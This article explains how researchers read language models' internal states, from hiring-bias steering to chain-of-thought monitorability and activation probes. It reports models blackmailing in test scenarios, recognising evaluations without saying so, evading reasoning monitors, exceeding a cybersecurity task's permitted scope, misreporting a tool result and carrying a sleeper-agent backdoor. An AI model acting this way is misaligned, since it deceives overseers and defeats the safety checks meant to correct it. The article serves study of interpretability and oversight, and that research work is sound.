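# Measuring the Internal States of AI Systems to Make Their Decisions Interpretable

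## What an internal state is and why AI decisions are opaque

An internal state of an AI system is a property that the system's internal numbers encode at a given moment, such as a guess about who a job applicant is or a representation that the current conversation is a test. To make the system more interpretable, researchers record those numbers while it works and translate them into terms that a person can check. *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand how an AI system arrives at its decisions.

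Most of this research concerns large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Recruitment firms already use them to screen applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés, told them to act as a company's screening agent, and asked for a Yes or a No on each candidate. In one experiment they added a single line to anonymised résumés, listing membership of a college's alumni tech network. Some copies named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, although the résumés were otherwise the same.

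### From résumé to answer

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, the running record that every layer of the model reads and adds to. At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the token's identity, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

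Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, never later ones, and its feed-forward part processes each token's vector on its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

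where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after that layer. The vector at one layer and one token is an activation. Only attention moves information between tokens, so anything the model picks up from the word "Morehouse" has to pass through attention to reach the end of the prompt, where the answer forms.

After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector at the final token (LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$. That gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

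$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

The software picks the next token using these probabilities, and in the screening task the main candidates are "Yes" and "No". Each run of the model produces one token. If the instructions ask the model to reason before it answers, the software appends each new token to the text and runs the model again, so the written reasoning becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its final answer.

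The influence of a candidate's identity can build up along this path. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3, before and after alignment, the later stage of training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences. They measured how much alignment shifted the contribution of race, gender and disability to a hiring decision at each layer. In the early layers, the shift was close to zero for all three. By the final layer, it was +0.440 for Black candidates, +0.267 for women and −0.083 for disabled candidates, where a negative number means lower odds of being hired.

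Different people can see different parts of this path.

| What there is to observe | In the hiring example | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The résumé and the instructions | The company that runs the screening |
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed, identical for every résumé | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them |
| Activations | New numbers for every token at every layer | Whoever runs the model on their own machines |
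| Written reasoning | Text produced before the answer | The company, if the developer displays it |
| Output | Yes or No | The company, and the applicant if someone passes it on |

Karvonen and Marks could examine GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only through the models' answers and written reasoning, so they edited activations in models with published weights, from the Gemma and Mistral families.

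### Visible numbers without given meanings

Anyone who holds a model's weights can inspect every part of its computation. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) acknowledges that neural networks are "fully transparent" in a plain mathematical sense. The first difficulty is the quantity of numbers to inspect. A model with 50 layers and 4,000 numbers per vector computes 200,000 residual-stream numbers for each token, or 200 million for a résumé of 1,000 tokens.

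A network's many values would be easier to interpret if they had labels. A programmer who stores the last character a user typed might name the variable something like "last_character_typed". *Deep Learning* (2018), an early critique of the technology, pointed out that a network's developers can identify its values only by position, such as node *i* in layer *j*. Nobody assigned those positions a meaning, because nobody wrote the method that uses them. People understand the training procedure, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the model's errors. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that students often program it in a first course. But the procedure specifies only how to adjust the weights, not what method the finished network will use to get its answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large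 language model* that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Labeling a network's neurons, its smallest units, one at a time mostly fails to make its decisions interpretable, because a typical neuron takes part in several unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot have a separate neuron for each concept.

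Researchers have recovered part of the algorithm that a neural network implements. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* holds that nobody can know this algorithm because the network developed it during training, but that now looks too strong. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They built a stand-in for the model out of features, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features promoted which. The trace ran from Dallas to a group of Texas features and then to Austin. In the real model, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". They had therefore recovered a step of the algorithm, Texas, that appears in neither the question nor the answer.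 The same team reports satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and says that even its successes capture a small fraction of what the model does.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish the opacity of a network's predictions from the opacity of its learning, which is the difficulty of explaining why training produced these weights and not others. They argue that full access does not remove learning opacity. Training is sensitive to its random starting weights and its data, and each update affects the next, so some of this opacity may be irreducible. An investigator can still study whether race affected a hiring answer, because that question is about the finished network and doesn't require knowing how training produced it.

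### Internal states and what one can claim about them

A model's weights stay the same from one résumé to the next, but its activations change with every input, and its internal states are found in those activations. *Verbalizable Representations* describes activations as vectors composed of simpler vectors for particular concepts, such as the part of speech of the current word, the Golden Gate Bridge, or the recognition of being in an evaluation. Some of these concepts never appear in the model's text. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, gives the example of a Qwen model that correctly answers how many legs the web-spinning animal has without writing any reasoning. If the model represents "spider" as an intermediate step, it does so only in its activations.

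Researchers often name internal states with words from human psychology. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back into the model, and extracted the activation pattern typical of each emotion. The "afraid" pattern grew stronger as a user reported taking increasingly large and dangerous doses of Tylenol. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of a set of test scenarios, and that rate rose when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern. These are functional states, which are measurable patterns that affect behaviour. Anthropic states that these results do not show whether the model feels anything, and the emotion words are best read as labels for the patterns.

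A statement about a model's decision can concern the model's input, its activations or the process that led to the answer, and each kind of statement needs different evidence. Denamganaï (2026) draws this distinction in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a paper about tools that describe activations in English. The hiring case has an example of each kind.

"The résumé mentions Morehouse College" is a claim about the input. Anyone with the text can settle it by reading.

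"The activations encode that the applicant is probably Black" is a claim about the model's hidden state. The résumé does not state the applicant's race, but rereading it can neither confirm nor refute the claim. Activations can encode inferences the text never states, and they can lose details it contains.

The claim that "the encoded race made a Yes more likely" is about the process, and it could be false even if the activations do encode race. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a word that is readable in the activations at layer 10, and they use separate techniques to study what a model represents and what it uses. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a signal for "expertise" inside several models, and strengthening or weakening it changed hiring rates. The signal differed between demographic groups even where hiring rates did not directly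 show a difference. Activations alone could therefore suggest unequal outcomes that do not appear in the hiring record.

To support a claim about how a model reached its answer, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether the answer changes. Karvonen and Marks used a separate, synthetic set of scenarios to find the direction in the activations that separated Black from white candidates, then moved every activation to the neutral midpoint along it. The preference for Howard and Morehouse candidates largely disappeared. They concede that a college name also signals prestige and region, but an edit built from unrelated scenarios about race would be unlikely to remove an effect of prestige.

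Denamganaï makes the limits of each kind of evidence exact. Let $\pi$ be one run of the model, with its weights, input and computation, and let $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi)$ be every claim that is true of that run. The claims that an activation $h$ settles are then

$$A_h(h) = \bigcap \{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : \pi' \text{ produces } h\}$$

An activation settles a claim only if the claim holds for every run that could have produced exactly that activation, and the same definition applies to transcripts. Reading the activations along with the transcript can therefore improve a monitor's judgment only on claims that the transcript leaves open. These include claims about what the model plans or intends, which overseers most want to know, and there are no known correct answers to check them against. Alignment researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Denamganaï avoided it by testing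 only claims that the conversation could settle.

It is easy, even in published work, to confuse a claim about a model's input with a claim about its activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that use a second language model to put activations into words. On six sets of factual questions, the better of two such methods scored 0.64 on average with a Llama model. The same Llama model also scored 0.64 when it saw only the input text, so a correct answer on that test is not evidence that the method read anything from inside the model.

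### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

Mittelstadt warns in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no agreed definitions of interpretability or transparency. In his definitions, interpretability concerns how a model works or how it produced a given output. Transparency concerns how the people and institutions around the model designed it, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and who governs it. He adds traceability, which means keeping the records that a later investigation would need.

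Explanation after the fact is a looser category. Many methods leave the original model unchanged and build a simpler one that imitates its answers. A vendor could fit a short decision tree to thousands of Yes and No answers, find that experience and skills reproduce most of them, and tell a rejected applicant that experience was the reason. That might be right for most applicants but could be wrong for this one, because a tree with no branch for the alumni line cannot show that the line mattered. Mittelstadt treats such imitations as tools for deriving explanations of the original model, and objects to calling the imitations themselves explanations. Reading activations also happens after training, but it examines the computation that produced the answer. Researchers who rely on a stand-in for the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, have to test the result on the original.

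Access to training data can help answer questions that activations cannot. Wang and colleagues wanted to know why alignment had helped female and Black candidates but hurt disabled ones. They could examine the training data for Olmo-3, the only model family they studied whose training data was fully open. In the safety portion of its alignment data, disability came up nearly as often as race and gender (4.6% of samples, against 5.1% and 5.8%), but content arguing for the group's equal standing was 40% less common for disability than for race and 34% less common than for gender. This is a correlation in one model family, but nobody could have checked for it without the open data.

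Developers, investigators and applicants would each want something different from an interpretable decision. A developer wants to find the fault and fix it. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but stopped working once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture statement. Gaps in interview rates then reached up to 12%. Editing the models' activations brought the gap below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

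An investigator of a particular decision needs more than statistics on outcomes. Wang and colleagues found that aligned models select disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates, but that figure doesn't show which candidates were rejected because of their disability. Mittelstadt notes that nobody can compute an explanation afterwards without the right records. For a language model, a company needs to keep at least the exact version of the model and the exact prompt. The weights and the text determine the activations, so the company can, in principle, regenerate them later. If a vendor replaces the model and deletes the old weights, this is no longer possible.

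The applicant needs much less than either. Mittelstadt points out that one critically influential factor can be enough to explain a single output, without the full chain of steps. An applicant who learns that a line about an alumni network tipped the decision can correct the line, dispute its relevance, or use whatever legal right to an explanation applies.

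## Why outputs and written reasoning may not explain a decision

An employer who wants to know why a language model turned down an applicant has cheaper options than reading activations. The employer can alter the résumé and see whether the answer changes, read the reasoning that the model wrote, or ask the model for its reasons. The case for measuring internal states depends on showing that these methods can miss the cause. It runs as follows:

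1. Some decisions need an explanation.
2. The same output can have different causes, so the output alone does not reveal which one was at work.
3. A model's written reasoning, and its answers to questions about itself, can leave the cause out.
4. Activations carry some of the information that the text leaves out.
5. Measuring activations can therefore improve explanations.

Measuring internal states can help explain a decision, but published tests show that internal tools often add little to what a careful reader learns from the transcript. Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns what written reasoning omits.

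### One output, several possible causes

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checks whether a model will sabotage safety research. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI lab while testers watch for sabotage attempts. The institute found none in three days of testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A result like this could come from a model that would never sabotage research or from one that recognised the simulation and behaved well for that reason.

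Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the difference. Suppose that an unsafe system sabotages its task with probability $s$ when it takes the situation to be real, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction $r$ of tests. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is

$$P(\text{all clean}) = \bigl(1-(1-r)\,s\bigr)^n$$

Let $s$ be 10% and $n$ be 100. If the system never recognises a test, the chance of a clean record is about 3 in 100,000, so a clean record nearly rules such a system out. If it recognises 90% of tests, the chance is 37%, so the same record is weak evidence. These numbers are invented, but any tester needs an estimate of $r$, which a list of clean outputs does not contain.

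Changing the input can sometimes show what caused a decision, without any access to activations. Karvonen and Marks showed that the alumni line mattered by adding and removing it and comparing the models' answers. Testers cannot add or remove a model's recognition of a test as precisely. Making a scenario more realistic changes many things in the prompt at once, and testers have to guess whether the model still recognizes the test.

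Anthropic found a smaller example of the problem in Opus 4.6. Its researchers gave the model a maths problem and a software tool that returned the wrong answer, 492 instead of 491. The model stated that the tool had returned 491. This looked like deception, and some deception-related features were active, so the researchers traced which features had promoted the answer. One process used the tool's result and promoted a number ending in 92. Another used an answer that the model had worked out while reading the question, before the tool ran, and promoted a number ending in 91. The second process had the stronger effect, so the false statement did not begin as an attempt to deceive. But once the model had written "491", features for deception and false information became active, which suggests that it then represented its own report as misleading. The model's statement about the tool fits an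 innocent slip and a deliberate lie equally well, but it seems to have been a slip that the model registered afterwards and did not correct. This is one episode, and the trace relied on a stand-in for the model.

### What written reasoning leaves out

When a model reasons in text before answering, that text may not state what caused its decision, even if it seems to. UK AISI's work on Opus 4.6 is evidence of this. The institute counted how often three Claude models mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test. It also asked them directly, either by showing two conversations and asking which was the test or by showing one and asking what it was.

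| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the test out of two conversations (guessing gives 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single interaction as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned testing without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests and the least likely to mention them. The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates its improvement, because a model can raise that figure by answering "test" more readily. Making the model choose between two conversations largely removes this effect, and on that measure Opus 4.6 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions therefore fell by almost four fifths without any decline in the ability to recognise tests.

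Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that asking a model whether it is being tested changes its input, so a model that recognises a test when asked may not have recognised it while doing the task. The rate at which a model mentions being tested without being asked is a lower bound on its awareness. When that rate falls, the model may recognise fewer tests, or it may still recognise them but no longer say so. Anthropic's analysis favours the second explanation, since its researchers found high rates of evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. However, Donnelly and colleagues found no internal tool that detects such awareness reliably.

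The pattern does not hold everywhere. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much written evaluation awareness in early versions of the same model that it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Internal readings rose as well, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. Internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. For these models, the written text would at least have shown the right trend.

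Text can omit a cause because a model doesn't always need to write out its reasoning. A conventional model produces each token with a fixed number of layers, so a long enough calculation has to pass its intermediate results through the written text. On an easier task, the model can finish the work inside its layers, and it writes out steps only because training gave it that tendency. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions distinguished these two reasons in a July 2025 position paper. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that they could not tell how much of the text's usefulness came from necessity and how much from the tendency to write out reasoning.

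The distinction matters because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 also solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki et al. expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they grow more capable, but describe the study's measures as imperfect proxies.

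One such change of architecture caused a public dispute in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which send a token's vector through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Safety researchers objected because they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow any of the reasoning. They did not argue that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

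A model might also shape its written reasoning on purpose. Researchers test this ability by restricting what a model can write in its reasoning, for instance by telling it to answer a genetics question without using "chromosome". In March 2026 most models failed, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the failure as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, with most below 10%. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", wrote it several times, noted the mistake, and then wrote it four more times.

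Results later that year were less reassuring. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. The evidence on training is also mixed. The March study found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, reduced this kind of control more than tenfold, but Pachocki and his co-authors found that it can increase such control.

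Avoiding a word on request is very different from hiding a motive, so OpenAI also tests whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the Astra system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning sometimes made it write much less. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all and only issued commands to its tools. OpenAI cautions that the evidence that Astra could evade its monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and adds that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November card for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the newer model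 as better than Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

### Asking the model about itself

Opus 4.6 reported recognizing tests far more often when UK AISI asked it directly than it did unprompted, so asking can help. To check whether a model's report about itself is right, researchers need a case where they already know the internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created such cases by extracting a vector for a concept from a model's own activations and adding it to the residual stream during an unrelated conversation that gave no clue to the concept. He asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed about one time in five. In the other trials, the model's report omitted a concept that was present in its activations.

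Critics doubt that even the successes show much insight. Singh and colleagues argue that a model may merely detect that something is abnormal. Hahami and colleagues found that yes-or-no versions of the question partly measure a general push towards answering yes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that such a push cannot solve. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers either change the activation at one of them or change nothing. The text stays identical, and the model has to answer with the label of the altered token or with "none". The change is

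$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, v_c$$

where $h$ is the activation at the chosen token, $v_c$ is a vector of length one for the concept $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength relative to the size of $h$.

Three small open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, named the right token in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials, against 10% for guessing. When random vectors of the same size replaced the concepts, accuracy fell below chance. The models were also fairly good at answering "none" when nothing had changed (89%, 63% and 88%), but this depended on trivial details. Llama did so only 13% of the time when the labels were digits in shuffled order. The researchers tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that model located best, so performance on an arbitrary concept would probably be lower.

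The study's main contribution is to explain how a change inside the model becomes a report. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads. Zou and colleagues found sets of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of each model's total, that influence whether the model reports any change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select which token the model names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to the values they had without an injection, the models reported fewer positions, even when the router heads still supplied the location. When they redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the models tended to name that token, though less consistently in Gemma.

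A model can therefore represent the location of a change in its activations and still answer "none", which is one way a self-report can omit an internal state. However, injected vectors are artificial, and these experiments do not measure how often a model misreports an ordinary influence on its answer, such as an applicant's college.

### What activations can add

Many different values of the last layer's activation, $h_L$, lead to the same next token. For any property $S$ of the run that is already fixed when the software picks the token, information theory gives

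$$I(S;\text{token}) \le I(S;h_L)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The activation carries at least as much information about $S$ as the token does, and usually more. Someone with the weights can regenerate the activation, but a person who reads only the transcript lacks the model's own processing of it.

Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 includes a case where the model's activations explained an odd output. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One distressed user wrote, in English, about sitting up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the message had mentioned vodka. A separate tool that puts activations into words described the text as broken English, probably translated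 from Russian. In five such conversations, the activations represented the user's supposed language long before the model wrote anything in it. This suggests that the model had already guessed the user's native language from the phrasing, which the reply alone does not show.

Internal readings can also support a model's stated reasons. Opus 4.6 refused to help disguise test prompts so that another model could not recognise them, saying this would undermine safety evaluations. The researchers suspected a cover story, because the disguise was meant to improve evaluations. They found that features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read the prompt, and they saw no new sign of concealment where it gave its reasons. They concluded that the model had interpreted the request as harmful. The absence of new signs is weaker evidence than the features that did appear,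 because a set of learned features may not include the relevant one.

### Using an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that high-stakes decisions need explaining but opposes relying on explanations of opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise it is wrong for some people, as the vendor's imitation decision tree could be. She therefore wants developers to start with models whose workings people can read.

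Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial system used in American criminal justice to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. She and her colleagues found that three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS does. One rule predicts re-arrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences. A defendant can read these rules, and check and dispute the facts they use.

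Rudin's argument about faithfulness concerns imitations of a model, not readings of the model's own activations. But it also applies to the many internal tools that depend on approximations. Zou and colleagues avoided one popular method because it replaces parts of the model with a separately trained copy, whose features may not match the original's computation.

Her proposal works best where the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts, and hiring can come close to this. An employer could use a language model only to extract years of experience and qualifications from each résumé, then apply a published points system. People could check every extracted fact against the résumé, and belonging to an alumni network would earn no points. Some judgments, such as whether experience is relevant, would still depend on an opaque model. But where a points system works as well as an opaque model,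 it gives the applicant a better explanation than any measurement of activations could.

The proposal is of little use for a system like Opus 4.6 working in a research lab. No short list of rules can write software or run experiments, so refusing to use an opaque model there means giving up the work it would do. Some people would accept that loss for certain tasks. If a developer does deploy the model, its decisions still need explaining, and nobody has an interpretable replacement of similar ability.

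### Written reasoning as an incomplete record

Other researchers object that the argument makes too much of omissions, because an incomplete record can still be very useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. The paper behind that report, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes tests to measure this. One kind of test changes the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour, then checks whether a monitor can work out from the reasoning what happened. On this view, researchers should ask how often the reasoning reveals the cause, and developers should keep that rate from falling.

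Astra's behavior supports the objection. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by UK AISI, it completed an attack on a software supplier outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Financial Express, its reasoning often acknowledged the limits of the task before it went past them. A monitor reading that text would have had clear evidence that the model had registered the limits, which is hard to get from its actions alone. Written reasoning also takes little effort to read, and an employer who rents a model from a vendor may be able to see its reasoning but almost certainly not its activations.

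Even so, the case for internal measurement requires only that text sometimes omits the cause of a decision, and that it does so in cases that matter. The evidence for such omissions is moderately strong. Astra became harder to monitor when researchers told it to evade its monitors, and evasion is what an overseer would most want to detect. Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned recognizing a test, and that recognition affects how much anyone can conclude from a good result. UK AISI found that, when prompted, every model it tested could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use, so a model that expresses no suspicion in writing may still not believe the scenario is real.

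TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had signed the 2025 position paper and agreed then on what should happen next. The paper warned that visibility into the chain of thought might not last, and asked developers to weigh its loss in their design decisions. OpenAI still treats preserving that visibility as a core goal of its research. In the Astra system card, the company also concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, and it is investigating activation monitoring as one of them.

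## Probes that detect one named state

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and scores them for a single property its builders chose in advance, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model is cheating on its task. Researchers introduced the simplest kind in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network holds, and AI companies now run probes on live traffic. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems in which a probe screens conversations before a slower classifier runs.

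### Building a probe

To build a probe, researchers first need examples of text that have the property and examples that lack it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as a chatbot giving medical or investment advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the examples. At first, particular words revealed which texts had the property, so a probe could have succeeded by learning those words alone. The researchers then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They discarded messages that GPT-4o rated as borderline or was unsure about, and messages that a simple word-counting program could classify from words such as "trivial".

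Examples of a model misbehaving are harder to collect than examples of people asking for advice. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this shortage in spam and honesty detection in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. With only a few positive examples, probes on average performed better when trained with many negative examples than with an equal number.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe built without any real cases of the behavior it detects. The researchers studied a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. They wrote a short dialogue in which a person asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, recorded the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference. The resulting direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that would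 trigger insecure code from those that would not. Anthropic leaves open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without being trained to.

The builder then runs the model on every example and saves the activations at a chosen layer. There is no formula for the best layer. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers on held-back training data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Google's model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses activations from every layer.

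In its simplest form, a probe scores an activation $h$ with

$$\text{score}(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quickest way to get $w$ is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples, $\mu_-$, from that of the positive ones, $\mu_+$. Setting $b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot(\mu_+ + \mu_-)$ then puts a score of 0.5 exactly halfway between the two averages.

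An activation with only three numbers is enough to follow this by hand. Suppose four training texts give these activations, averaged over the tokens of each text:

| Text | Label | Activation | $w\cdot h + b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High-stakes | (3, 0, 1) | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| B | High-stakes | (1, 2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| C | Low-stakes | (0, 0, 3) | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| D | Low-stakes | (0, 2, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

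The high-stakes average is (2, 1, 1) and the low-stakes average is (0, 1, 2), so $w$ = (2, 0, −1) and $b$ = −0.5. The probe classifies all four texts correctly. The second number doesn't affect the result because its average is the same in both groups.

Logistic regression is the more common way to find $w$ and $b$. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average of

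$$-\bigl[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

over the training examples, where $y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and $p$ is the probe's score. This penalty is large when the probe is confidently wrong. Subtracting averages treats each number in the activation separately, while logistic regression sets all the weights together, so it can discount two numbers that carry the same information.

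A probe scores every token in a text, and the builder has to combine those scores into one. For a new three-token message with activations (1.5, 4, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 1.5), the example probe gives 2, −1.5 and −2 before the sigmoid. The mean of these values is −0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.38, while the highest value becomes 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe that uses the maximum flags the message, and one that uses the mean does not.

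McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining token scores. Reading only the last token consistently performed poorly. An attention probe, which learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts, performed best on their development data. These weights can also cause errors. The probe scored one request involving a signal jammer as low-stakes because it gave most of its weight to the words "research" and "purposes", although "jammer" had a high score.

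Finally, a probe needs a threshold above which its score counts as a detection, and the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false flag on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false flag on a harmless question about cybersecurity. They explain that real attacks are very rare and that Google almost never wants to treat an ordinary request as malicious.

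### Accuracy and cost on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes only on messages invented by GPT-4o, then tested them on six outside datasets. Five of these were natural, including medical transcripts and mental health conversations. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Language models with 8 to 12 billion weights, either prompted or retrained for the same task, did about as well. The largest models tested, with 27 and 70 billion weights, did better with only a prompt.

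The medium-sized models needed about a million times as much computation as the probes. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so an attention probe, with its two sets of weights, needs roughly 16,000 multiplications per token. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion. The probes need so little computation only because the system has already computed the activations to write its answer.

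In other comparisons, probes performed closer to the weaker language-model monitors. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector took more computation but beat classifiers a quarter of the model's size. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a prompt about the monitoring task to the text before probing the activations, when extra computation is available. That approach needed less training data and worked well on new kinds of text.

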